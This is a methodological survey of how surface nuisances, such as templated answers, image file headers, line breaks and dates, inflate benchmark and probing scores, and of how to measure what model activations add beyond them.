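VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, such as how many chairs a room contains or in which order objects appear. Templates generate most of the questions, so the answers follow regular patterns. For example, more than half of the counting answers are "2". Brown and colleagues trained a random forest on non-visual features: the objects and directions named in the question, the answer options, the question type, and statistics of the answers in the training folds, such as the average size of a dishwasher. For questions about object size, the object's average size accounts for 96.8% of the forest's total feature importance.

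The score is an average over all questions. Multiple-choice answers count as right or wrong, and numerical answers earn credit for being close. Always giving the most frequent answer for each type of question scores 34.0. The forest scores 43.0 with questions split randomly across folds and 38.8 with all questions about a scene kept in one fold.

The fall of 4.2 points measures how much the forest gained from having seen other questions about the same scene. For example, if one question asks which of the sofa, the lamp and the table appears first in a video, its answer partly reveals the answer to the same question about the sofa, the lamp and the bed. Brown and colleagues found that most of the fall came from such questions about order of appearance. Typical sizes and counts remained useful to the forest after the grouping, because objects such as dishwashers are about the same size in every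 home. Roughly half of the forest's 9.0-point lead over the frequency baseline therefore depends on familiar scenes, and the other half carries over to new ones.

The score of 43.0 is the right comparison for a probe tested on familiar scenes, and 38.8 is the right one for a probe tested on new scenes. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both.

How much grouping matters depends on the dataset and the learner. On CV-Bench, which asks about single images, grouping the questions by image lowered the forest's score only from 56.1 to 55.7, while guessing scores 41.8. Some of the dataset's shortcuts hold across images. For example, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions about them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42. Brown and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text of the VSI-Bench questions. Its gain over the untuned model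 fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points under grouping, so it relied much less on familiar scenes than the forest did on the same questions.

They warn that the forest's score describes the benchmark and not how well a model would do without the images, because the forest's columns contain averages of correct answers, which an ordinary model would not have. They also warn that a low score does not prove that the images are necessary. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, training on the question text lowered Qwen2-7B's score by only 0.7 points. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images, most likely from general knowledge.

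Brown and colleagues also repaired VSI-Bench by removing questions. Their hand-written rules discard 54% of them, including 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. After the removal, the score of a video model fine-tuned on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, but stayed at 12.4 when the same number of questions was removed at random. They did not repeat the audit on the remaining questions, so the removal may have introduced new shortcuts that they did not detect.

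### File headers that predict brain tumours

Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited the public MRI collections used in much of the research on brain-tumour classification. They trained gradient-boosted trees on properties of the image files that do not describe the brain: width and height, aspect ratio, file size, bytes per pixel, colour mode and the tables that control JPEG compression. For the most widely used collection, they trained the trees on the 5,600 images in the official training split and tested them on the 1,600 in the official test split.

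The trees separated scans with and without a tumour at a balanced accuracy of 0.959. They also separated four classes, three tumour types and healthy brains, at 0.652, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The collection merges images from three sources, and all the scans without a tumour come from a different source than the tumour scans. Sahoo and colleagues reproduced the same fault with reasoning benchmarks, but here the metadata has no source column. File size and compression still indicate the source, so deleting a source column from a nuisance table does not remove the confound.

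On the same task, the nine neural networks that Vangala and colleagues trained scored between 0.830 and 0.989, with ResNet-50 at 0.967. The networks receive only pixels, at a fixed image size, so they cannot use the file header. They could still use traces that the source leaves in the pixels, such as brightness, framing or the effects of resizing. The header may not capture these traces, so the header score, like any other nuisance-only score, is better understood as a lower bound on the signal that the source provides. Vangala and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. Adding a few summaries of overall brightness raised the four-class score to 0.830, although a tumour can itself change the brightness of a scan.

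The official split does little to stop a classifier from exploiting images and patients it has seen in training. Vangala and colleagues found that 28.8% of the test images have a near-copy in the training split. They could trace 201 test images to an earlier release that identifies patients, and 95.5% of these share a patient with a training image. Removing the near-copies from the test split raised the networks' balanced accuracy by 0.009 on average, so duplicates do not explain the high scores, but removing them does not address the source confound.

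### Why the same shortcut scores 0.992 and 0.496

Vangala and colleagues used the header columns to predict whether children's chest X-rays showed healthy lungs or pneumonia. Five-fold cross-validation within the 5,216 training images gave a balanced accuracy of 0.992. Trees fitted to the training images scored 0.496 on the official test split of 624 images, which is about chance level.

Both results can be correct because they come from different test images. If file properties predict the diagnosis throughout the training images, trees trained on four folds can also predict it on the fifth. That relationship may not hold in the separate official test images.

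Vangala and colleagues report that the shortcut doesn't transfer but do not explain why. This could happen if, for example, every healthy training image were more than 1,500 pixels wide, every pneumonia one were narrower, and all the test images were 1,200 pixels wide. The trees would then classify every test image as pneumonia, getting all the pneumonia cases right and all the healthy ones wrong, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Alternatively, the test images may vary in width as much as the training images do, but without any connection to the diagnosis.

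The score shows only that the trees predicted pneumonia for nearly the same share of healthy children as sick children. Cross-validating the trees within the 624 test images could show whether file properties predict the diagnosis there. A score near 0.5 would suggest that they do not, while a high score would mean that they do, but in a different way than in the training split.

The result of 0.992 means that the training data contains a nearly perfect shortcut, and 0.496 means that this shortcut does not help on the official test. A probe that learned the shortcut would therefore score very well in cross-validation but poorly on the official split. The X-ray collection is a good control for duplicates, since Vangala and colleagues found none in it, but a poor control for header confounds, because the shortcut within its training split is stronger than the one they measured in the brain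 scans.

### Line breaks in machine-written text

*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* covers ten datasets of scientific texts, each with a human-written and a machine-written class. A logistic regression predicts the class from 27 features that measure size (4), word shape (4), punctuation (10), formatting (4) and other surface details such as digits and capital letters (5). In stratified five-fold cross-validation on up to 10,000 documents per class, its macro-F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) ranges from 0.833 to 0.997. Six of the ten datasets show the main patterns.

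| Set | Macro-F1, all columns | Macro-F1 after standardising the format | AUC, formatting only | AUC, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 preprint abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.503 |
| M4 preprint abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.635 |
| COLING-2025 preprint abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.613 |
| M4 peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.780 |
| IDMGSP paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.777 |
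| CHEAT abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.669 |

The human-written preprint abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line of 76 characters, while the language models returned each abstract as one block. Every human abstract in the M4 and SemEval sets also contains a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine-written ones. On the SemEval set, the rule "human if there is a double space" is right 99% of the time. The later COLING set no longer has the double-space difference, but 90.6% of its human abstracts contain line breaks, compared with 26.3% of the machine-written ones. The pattern is reversed in the paper introductions, where 24% of the machine-written texts and none of the human ones have line breaks. A detector that learned from preprint abstracts to treat line breaks as a sign of human writing would make errors on these introductions.

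Length is rarely the main cause. The SemEval classes have the same median length, 194 tokens, so a researcher who checked only length would have missed that the formatting columns separate them almost perfectly. The paper concludes that length is a confound in only two of the ten sets, the M4 peer reviews and the IDMGSP introductions. This slightly understates the problem, because length alone reaches an AUC between 0.61 and 0.67 on three more sets. The highest of these is not far below the 0.715 that all six columns together reach on TruthfulQA.

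Standardising line breaks, spaces, quotation marks and dashes removes the formatting cue but barely affects the other sets. The CHEAT abstracts differ in word length, which can't be changed without changing the words. The paper treats such differences as legitimate evidence of who wrote a text, but they would confound a truth probe trained on human-written truths and machine-written falsehoods.

The M4 preprint set stores each human abstract about five times, and the folds do not keep copies together, so the same abstract can appear in both training and test data. A logistic regression with 27 columns can't memorise many individual texts, so the effect on its score is probably small. Keeping near-copies on one side of the split changed macro-F1 by only about 0.005 on average for the paper's neural detectors, which were fine-tuned on the same sets.

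### Membership inference: how evaluation sets changed

A membership-inference attack tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. To evaluate such attacks, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) audited eight evaluation sets from 2023 and 2024. On each set, a simple classifier with no access to the model did better than the best published attack.

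| Evaluation set | Measure | Best attack | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Preprint snippets, before and after a cut-off | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Preprints, all earlier months against one | members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints, one month against the next | members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
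| LAION-MI (image captions) | members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Das and colleagues used cues from the text itself rather than a metadata table: dates, word counts, or short sequences of words or characters that are much more common among members. They typically chose these cues on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. Every word is a nuisance here, unlike in a truth dataset, because the attack is supposed to detect membership from the model's behaviour.

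Dataset builders have repeatedly tried to make members and non-members comparable. WikiMIA took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Checking only whether a text mentions a date from 2023 or later found 52.3% of the members at a 5% false positive rate. A later dataset used preprints from before March 2023 as members and those from March 2023 as non-members, so a paper citing nothing recent was almost certainly a member. Its successor compared preprints from February 2023 with those from March 2023, which removed nearly all of the classifier's advantage. The classifier found 2.7% of the members, compared with 1% for guessing. Even so, March papers were about 25 times as likely as February papers to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase from a conference template.

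Matching the two classes on one property often left them different on another. Both classes in the Gutenberg set contain only books published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg had meanwhile changed the text it adds at the start of each book, where links ending in ".htm" became ".html". A classifier identified 55.1% of the members from small differences like this in the first 1,000 characters, and 16.6% from the text of the books alone. The classes in LAION-MI were matched to be similar on average, but a few characters that the translation program could not produce occurred only in members.

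Das and colleagues concluded that researchers should probably discard all eight sets. They recommended evaluating attacks on models whose developers had divided the data at random before training, such as models trained on the Pile, a text collection with an official test set, or on random subsets of DataComp. If the developers then filtered the training part, the researcher has to apply the same filter to the other part. After a random division, no nuisance can predict membership except by chance. Researchers can use this solution for probing datasets only when they assign the label themselves, for example by choosing at random which statements get an instruction to deceive. It doesn't work for truth labels, because researchers can't choose at random which statements are true.

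### Comparing the audits

The five audits use different measures, so it is hard to tell which shortcut is strongest. The table below uses the accuracy bound to convert the scores to a minimum amount of label information, assuming the classes are equally common. Macro-F1 can replace accuracy here because it never exceeds accuracy when the classes are balanced. For WikiMIA, finding 94.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.95. The VSI-Bench score can't be converted this way because it includes partial credit for numerical answers.

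| Dataset | Columns | Learner | Split | Score | Information, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | six features of the answer | logistic regression | five folds, pairs together | accuracy 0.689 | 0.11 bits |
| HaluEval QA | the same six | logistic regression | five folds, pairs together | accuracy 0.944 | 0.69 bits |
| VSI-Bench | non-visual features, answer statistics | random forest | five folds, random or by scene | 43.0 or 38.8 | no conversion |
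| Brain scans | file properties | boosted trees | official test split | balanced accuracy 0.959 | 0.75 bits |
| Machine-written text | 27 surface features | logistic regression | five folds, copies not grouped | macro-F1 0.833 to 0.997 | 0.35 to 0.97 bits |
| WikiMIA | words | bag-of-words classifier | 80% training, 20% test | 94.7% at 5% false positives | 0.71 bits |

TruthfulQA's shortcut is the best known in this table and also the weakest. It comes largely from the subject matter. In most of the datasets with stronger shortcuts, a language model wrote one of the two classes, or the makers collected the classes from different archives or in different years. How a dataset's classes were produced is therefore a good first guide to how severe a confound is likely to be.

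Random folds, grouped folds and official splits can also lead to very different conclusions about the same columns. Scores in the next table are out of 100.

| Dataset | Baseline | Random folds | Grouped folds | Official test split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 34.0 | 43.0 | 38.8 (by scene) | |
| CV-Bench | 41.8 | 56.1 | 55.7 (by image) | |
| BookMIA | 50 | 91.4 | 80.3 (by author) | |
| Chest X-rays | 50 | 99.2 | | 49.6 |
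| Brain scans | 50 | | | 95.9 |

Grouping removes about half of the advantage over the baseline on VSI-Bench, a quarter on BookMIA and almost none on CV-Bench. The random-fold score does not predict this loss, since CV-Bench has a larger advantage than VSI-Bench but loses less of it. Official splits are not necessarily stricter than random folds. The X-ray split eliminates the header shortcut, but the brain-scan split preserves it and puts the same patients on both sides of the split.

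Each audit reports only one kind of learner for its table of columns, so the audits provide little evidence for choosing between linear and boosted models. Brown and colleagues come closest to a comparison. Their forest and language model flagged largely different questions for removal, but the two also had different inputs. The choice matters little for the preprint abstracts, where logistic regression already scores 0.997 and trees could add almost nothing. It matters more for low scores such as PIQA's 0.509, and for the 476 pairs that Audit-Prune kept, because a logistic regression could have missed an interaction confound in either. Namjoo and colleagues have released their data and code, so one could fit trees of depth one and depth two to the same six columns and compare the log losses.

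### Whether a probe uses the cue

An audit cannot show whether a probe uses the cue that the audit finds, and in some cases the cue cannot reach the network. The tokenizer of the language model DeBERTa discards line breaks and repeated spaces, whereas the tokenizer of the similar model RoBERTa keeps them. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* fine-tuned both models on the SemEval preprint abstracts. RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.997 and DeBERTa only 0.711, close to the 0.729 obtained from the surface columns once the formatting is standardised. The dataset's audit score is 0.997 whichever model is probed, but a probe on DeBERTa's activations could not use the line breaks.

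Negation words are part of the network's input, so a probe trained on TruthfulQA could easily rely on them. Finding out whether a particular probe does so requires experiments on the probe itself. In one such experiment, Namjoo and colleagues reversed the surface cues, and several classifiers trained on TruthfulQA fell below chance.

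## Do activations add anything to the nuisances?

A probe trained on TruthfulQA could rely on negation words and also detect truth. So when the nuisances predict the label, the researcher needs to know whether and by how much the activations improve on that prediction. The two common ways to calculate this can give different answers, even about whether there is any improvement.

### Subtraction and conditional probing

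Let L(N) be the held-out log loss of a classifier on the nuisances, L(A) that of a probe on the activations, and L(N, A) that of a model that takes both as input. The two calculations are

subtraction: L(N) − L(A)
conditional probing: L(N) − L(N, A)

Hewitt and colleagues, who proposed conditional probing, write both for any performance score where higher is better:

subtraction: Perf(A) − Perf(N)
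conditional probing: Perf(N, A) − Perf(N, 0)

The 0 is a vector of zeros that replaces the activations so that both models have the same number of inputs. Their N is a word embedding, a vector that depends only on the word, but the formulas work equally well for a table of nuisances. With log loss as the score, subtraction estimates the difference between two amounts of usable information (the information a chosen class of models can extract). Conditional probing estimates the conditional information, which is what the activations add about the label once the nuisances are known.

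Suppose the label is balanced and the three models have these log losses:

| Input | Log loss (bits) | Information about the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisances | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Activations | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Subtraction gives 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 bits, and conditional probing gives 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 bits. The results differ by L(A) − L(N, A) = 0.05 bits, the amount the nuisances add to the activations. Subtraction deducts these 0.05 bits from the activations' contribution because the probe can't get them from the activations alone. Conditional probing doesn't deduct them, because the joint model can get them from the nuisances.

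Subtraction and conditional probing can lead to opposite conclusions. If the log loss were 0.60 bits with the nuisances alone, 0.70 with the activations alone and 0.45 with both, subtraction would give −0.10 bits and conditional probing 0.15. A researcher who only subtracted would dismiss activations that contain 0.15 bits of information the nuisances lack. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous. It would do worse than a word embedding overall, since most words are unambiguous, but it would contain the information the embedding lacks.

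They found a mild version of this in ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word embeddings. Measured by subtraction, the first layer adds 0.20 bits about part of speech and the second adds 0.16, which suggests that the second layer has lost a fifth of the information. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so the second layer has mostly lost what the embedding already provides. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information also seems to fade in the later layers when measured by subtraction, but conditional probing shows that the part missing from the embedding persists much deeper into the network.

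In principle, conditional probing can never give a smaller answer than subtraction, because the joint model could ignore the nuisances and match the probe trained on activations alone. In practice, a fitted joint model can do worse than that probe. For sentiment in ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and colleagues report 0.18 bits by subtraction and 0.17 by conditional probing, so the joint model did slightly worse on held-out text.

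They used linear models throughout, which would be a mistake with a nuisance table. In the earlier example where only statements of medium length are true, a linear model of word count predicts the label no better than chance. Activations that encode distance from medium length would therefore seem to add a full bit, even though length alone determines the label. To avoid this, the nuisance part of both models has to be flexible. Even then, any information the activations add may be about a nuisance that is missing from the table.

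### Why subtracting accuracies misleads

The difference in accuracy between a probe and a nuisance-only classifier also depends on how many columns each has. Braun's preprint *Excess Separability* (2026) describes this problem in probes for contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training. The label is whether an item comes from the suspect benchmark or from a reference set believed absent from the training data. The two sets also differ as text, so an obvious statistic is the probe's accuracy minus the nuisance-only classifier's, at the layer where this difference is largest.

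Braun tested this statistic on artificial activations with 12 layers and 96 dimensions. The simulation included a surface difference between the sets but no contamination, so a test at the 5% level should give a false positive about 5% of the time.

| Dimensions of the nuisance set | Nuisance-only accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 0.609 | 0.53 |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 0.99 |

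The surface difference is equally strong in all three rows. But the classifier has to estimate a weight for every dimension from the same number of items, and the errors in these weights accumulate. Its accuracy therefore falls while the probe's stays the same, which widens the gap between them.

A rough calculation gives a similar pattern. Suppose the class averages are δ standard deviations apart, the noise is independent across d dimensions, and a classifier uses the difference between the averages of m training items as its weights. Its expected accuracy is then approximately

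Φ( δ² / (2√(δ² + 4d/m)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. With δ = 1 and 320 training items, the best possible accuracy is 69.1%. The classifier gets 67.9% with 12 dimensions, 63.2% with 96 and 55.0% with 1,200.

Shuffling the labels does not correct for this. After a shuffle, neither classifier can use the surface difference to predict the labels, so both score about 0.5 and the gap between their scores stays near zero, whatever the number of dimensions. The gap with the real labels then looks significant.

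When the baseline is a table of a dozen nuisances, subtracting its accuracy from the probe's usually understates what the activations contribute, because the activations have far more dimensions than the table and the probe therefore loses more accuracy to estimation error. Subtraction is more likely to overstate their contribution when the baseline consists of word or character counts, which can run to tens of thousands of columns. Braun's recommended nuisance set includes such counts.

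Conditional probing does not entirely avoid the problem. If a baseline with 1,200 columns captures only part of a surface difference, and the activations encode the same difference in 96 dimensions, adding the activations will improve the prediction even though they contain no new information. Keeping the table small helps, as does using a null that preserves the effect of the nuisances. The researcher can draw artificial labels from the nuisance-only classifier's predicted probabilities, refit both models and record the gain, as in Friedman and Popescu's test for interactions. In these artificial datasets the activations add no information by construction, so the gains show how much improvement estimation error alone can produce. But if the nuisance-only classifier underfits, the artificial labels depend too weakly on the nuisances and the test is too lenient.

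### A contrast between layers

Braun's solution is to compare the layers with each other. Each layer gets a weight w, the weights add up to zero, and the nuisance-only accuracy cancels:

Σ w_ℓ (accuracy_ℓ − nuisance accuracy) = Σ w_ℓ accuracy_ℓ

For example, if three layers have accuracies of 0.65, 0.68 and 0.71, weights of −1, 0 and 1 give a weighted sum of 0.06, regardless of the nuisance-only classifier's accuracy. In the simulation above, this kept the false positive rate at 0.025 or less for all three nuisance sets.

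But the contrast tests whether the classes become easier to separate in deeper layers, which indicates contamination only if the surface difference is equally easy to detect at every depth. When Braun made the simulated surface difference easier to detect in deeper layers, the false positive rate rose to 0.72. In a second simulation, noise built up from layer to layer, so accuracy fell with depth and the contrast could not detect contamination.

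Braun therefore estimates how accuracy changes with depth when there is no contamination. The method splits part of the reference set into two groups that differ in some surface feature and are about as easy to separate at the embedding layer as the real sets. The model should have seen neither group in training, so any trend in accuracy across layers must come from the surface difference. Subtracting this baseline from the contrast brought the false positive rate to between 0.03 and 0.08 in both simulations.

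The method was less successful on real models. Baseline accuracy varied across layers by only 3 to 4 percentage points when Braun compared the training and validation parts of the Pile, but by as much as 29 points on WikiMIA, where a nuisance-only classifier scored 0.86. A correction is therefore necessary. The most informative experiment used a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Other researchers had inserted a random subset of PIQA's test questions into its training data. Because the subset was random, the nuisance-only classifier scored only 0.51. Braun ran four tests, with the questions inserted either 7 or 50 times and the probe given either the full text or only the start. One was significant (p = 0.0075), but it used 7 insertions, although 50 should leave a stronger trace.

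That p-value treated the baseline as exact. Braun re-estimated the baseline with eight random seeds, and its standard deviation across seeds was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the permutation null. Once the null included this variation, p rose to 0.0745, and Braun drew no conclusion about contamination. The simulations had not revealed the problem because their surface feature closely tracked the real difference between the sets. A feature chosen for real text may not track it as closely. A nuisance-only score is also an estimate, so the interval for any gain over it has to include its error, for example by scoring both models on the same resample of the items.

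### How activations swamp the nuisance columns

Conditional probing needs a model that uses a few nuisance columns alongside thousands of activation dimensions, but standard fitting methods can effectively drop the nuisances. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), another single-author preprint, found this problem in probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is looped, meaning it runs the same 48 layers repeatedly on each token, here four times. Kirin combined the activations of three layers from all four loops, giving 3 × 4 × 2,048 = 24,576 dimensions.

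The joint probe rescaled every column to the same variance. It compressed all the columns together with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the items vary most, and then fitted a logistic regression to the result. Four surface columns, including text length and the average log probability of the tokens, contribute 0.016% of the table's total variance. Compression therefore discards them almost completely, however well they predict the label. In one dataset, Kirin found that the surface features kept 0.011% of the weight.

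A swamped joint model gives about the same predictions as the activations alone, so L(N, A) is close to L(A). Conditional probing then amounts to subtracting L(A) from L(N), and the researcher may not notice. In the example with log losses of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.35, the joint model would score 0.40 instead of 0.35, and the answer would be 0.20 bits instead of 0.25. Equal scores for the joint model and the activations alone are a warning sign. In one of Kirin's tests, both had an AUC of 0.763.

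Skipping the compression may not be enough, because regularisation can have a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 activation columns each contain a noisy copy of the length. A penalty on squared weights is 1 for a weight of 1 on the length column, but only 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001 if the same weight is spread evenly over the activation columns. The model will then mostly use the activations to get the length. A small weight on a nuisance column is therefore not evidence that the nuisance is harmless.

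Kirin's fix is to compress only the activations and then add the surface columns unreduced. For a nuisance table, one can also keep the log odds F_N from the nuisance-only classifier fixed and fit only the activation weights:

p = σ(F_N + **w** · **a** + b)

The penalty cannot shrink F_N, because F_N has no weight to fit. F_N comes from boosted trees, so it already includes any non-linear effect of length the trees found. For the training items, F_N has to come from inner folds. Otherwise it would be overconfident on items the trees had already seen, and the probe would have too few errors left to correct.

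### Predicting correct answers early in the reasoning

Kirin applied the fix to artificial logic questions, each asking whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. The probe used the activations up to the 48th token of the model's reasoning, and Kirin excluded responses that had stated an answer by then.

On a first set of 599 questions, the activations had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token log probabilities. The reported gain of 0.243 is just the difference between these two AUCs, because the activations overwhelmed the log probabilities in the joint probe. The baseline also had no measure of question difficulty, although proof depth and prompt length alone had an AUC of 0.686.

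For a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin fixed the analysis in advance and added six facts about each question to the baseline: the correct option, the depth of the proof, the length of the prompt, and how many rules, facts and variables the question contains. This baseline had an AUC of 0.681, the activations 0.683, and both together 0.734. Subtracting the baseline's AUC from that of the activations gives a gain of 0.002, while the conditional gain, from adding the activations to the baseline, is 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). Whether the interval excludes zero depends on an arbitrary detail of how the software assigns questions to folds; it excluded zero for 16 of the 31 assignments Kirin tried.

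Kirin also compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which holds every fact about the question constant. The activation probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), while the baseline did so in 52%, so the probe detects more than difficulty. However, its signal is closely tied to timing. Among all 237 pairs, the probe correctly ranked 76% of those in which the incorrect answer appeared earlier in the text than the correct one, but only 52% of the others. The probe may mostly be detecting reasoning that is about to end in a hasty answer.

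A classifier on the words and character sequences of the prompt and the same 48 tokens did just as well, getting 75% of the held-out pairs right. On these pairs, the activations therefore add information beyond the facts about the question, but nothing measurable beyond the text. The signal isn't necessarily a confound, because text can carry the intended property, but the result is not evidence of hidden knowledge. Kirin did not establish the effect elsewhere. The probe got 53% of pairs right on school maths problems and 57% on another version of the model, and both intervals include 50%.

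### Detecting errors in responses

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, avoided swamping by reducing the activations to a single score. They divided the information available without activations into five blocks:

- the answer itself
- surface features such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples
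- the prompt

They fitted one logistic regression to each of the five blocks and another to the activations from a layer about 70% of the way through the network. A final logistic regression combined the five block scores, with or without the activation score as a sixth input. They trained it only on scores for items left out of the first-stage training. The five-block baseline is much stricter than a nuisance table because it includes the words of the answer.

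They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model must name the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and a response counts as an error if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task is multiple choice. Li and colleagues report all three scores, as does Kirin, so we can compare the two calculations directly. All figures are AUCs or differences between them.

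| Study | Task | Baseline | Activations | Both | Subtraction | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | −0.045 | 0.002 |
| Li and colleagues | recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | −0.056 | 0.004 |
| Li and colleagues | multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Li and colleagues | multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.045 | 0.060 |
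| Kirin | logic questions, second set | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.002 | 0.053 |

All four gains that Li and colleagues report from adding activations have intervals above zero. The activations predict errors best on the recall task but add least there, because the identifier alone gives an AUC of 0.983 for Qwen. Some of that score may come from memorisation, since the same identifier can appear in both the training and test data. Li and colleagues say they cannot estimate how well the results carry over to new identifiers.

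Part of the contrast between the tasks comes from the AUC scale. One minus the AUC is the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, and for Qwen, adding the activations corrects about 14% of those pairs on recall and 16% on multiple choice. A gain of 0.002 is therefore more substantial than it looks when the baseline is already 0.989, though it may still be too small to matter in practice.

The gain from activations also depends heavily on how complete the baseline is. Llama usually explains its multiple-choice answers, but the original baseline included only the text of the chosen option. Adding the full response raised the baseline from 0.747 to 0.769 but hardly changed the joint score, so the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the token probabilities and sample agreement lowered Qwen's multiple-choice baseline from 0.820 to 0.568. The gain rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the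 joint score fell from 0.849 to 0.825. The gain is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline and joint scores.

### Refusal, confabulation and correctness

The activations added much more for predicting refusals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, also a single-author preprint, uses 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts or events after the models' training data ends. Small models answer correctly, refuse or confabulate (confidently give a wrong answer). Linear probes use the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced anything.

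The paper compares each probe with the strongest of four baselines. The first uses the words of the question, and the second uses numerical features of the text. The third adds the subject area to the numerical features, and the fourth also adds the expected difficulty. The margins below are accuracy differences in percentage points. PopQA is a separate benchmark of factual questions, and the samples drawn from it have equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

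| Prediction | Model | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or confabulation | Qwen3-1.7B | 7.4 |
| Refusal or confabulation | Gemma 2 2B | 16.3 |
| Refusal or confabulation | Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 |
| Correct or not | Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4 |
| Correct or not, PopQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 |
| Correct or not, PopQA | Qwen3-4B | 5.8 |
| Correct or not, PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 |

Each of these margins is the probe's score minus the baseline's, so it can't show how much the activations add to the question's features. On obscure questions, Qwen3-1.7B's correctness probe did 2.5 points worse than the baseline, but the activations could still contain something that the baseline lacks. Other choices favour the probe. Its score is the best of 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best of only four, and the paper acknowledges that this produces a slightly positive margin even when there is no signal. The word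 baseline also has many columns for only 784 questions, which could lower its accuracy, as in Braun's simulation. Margins of two or three points are therefore consistent with the activations adding nothing, but margins of 16 and 25 points are much harder to explain this way.

It makes sense that refusal is easier to predict than correctness. The last activations of the prompt determine the first word of the response, and Qwen's refusals almost always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". The ten output tokens that score highest along the refusal probe's direction are all versions of "as". The probe seems to detect the opening that the model is about to write, which the wording of the question only partly predicts. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world that the network may not represent.

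Llama's small margin for refusal probably reflects its behaviour on this question set. It refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, and confabulated on only 12. Since nearly all of these questions mention a year, the text is almost enough to predict whether Llama will refuse. On PopQA and another benchmark, TriviaQA, the activations predicted its refusals 18 to 25 points better than the baselines.

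The large margin for Llama's correctness on PopQA is more surprising. Model size doesn't explain it, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and has a margin of only 5.8 points. Refusals explain little of it, since about 83% of the margin remains without them. The paper points out that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and incorrectly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. That training could have made correctness easier to read from the activations. But the three models differ in many other ways, and the paper does not test the explanation by training a model with and without that step.

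## What produces a high score, and experiments that tell the causes apart

Suppose a dataset has 500 positive and 500 negative items, and a yes/no nuisance matches the label on 850 of them.

| Nuisance | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 425 | 75 |
| Absent | 75 | 425 |

A nuisance-only classifier gets 85% accuracy on this dataset, and the nuisance carries 0.39 bits of information about the label. A researcher can't tell from the counts why the nuisance predicts the label. Depending on the reason, controlling for the nuisance may remove an artefact or part of the property they want to study.

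### Four causes of the same 85%

The dataset's builder may have tied the label to the source. Suppose a dataset has 500 true statements, 85% of them from textbooks, and 500 false statements, 85% of them from chat logs. Moving a sentence from a textbook to a chat log would not change whether it is true, so controlling for source removes an artefact. The best remedy is to rebuild the dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements from each source. If that is impractical, the researcher can match, by keeping 75 items from each of the four label-source cells, or reweight, by counting each item in the two small cells 5.67 times (425/75). Matching leaves 300 items. Reweighting keeps all 1,000, but the results are only about as precise as those from 510 equally weighted items, because 150 items carry half the total weight. Neither method works if each source supplies only one label.

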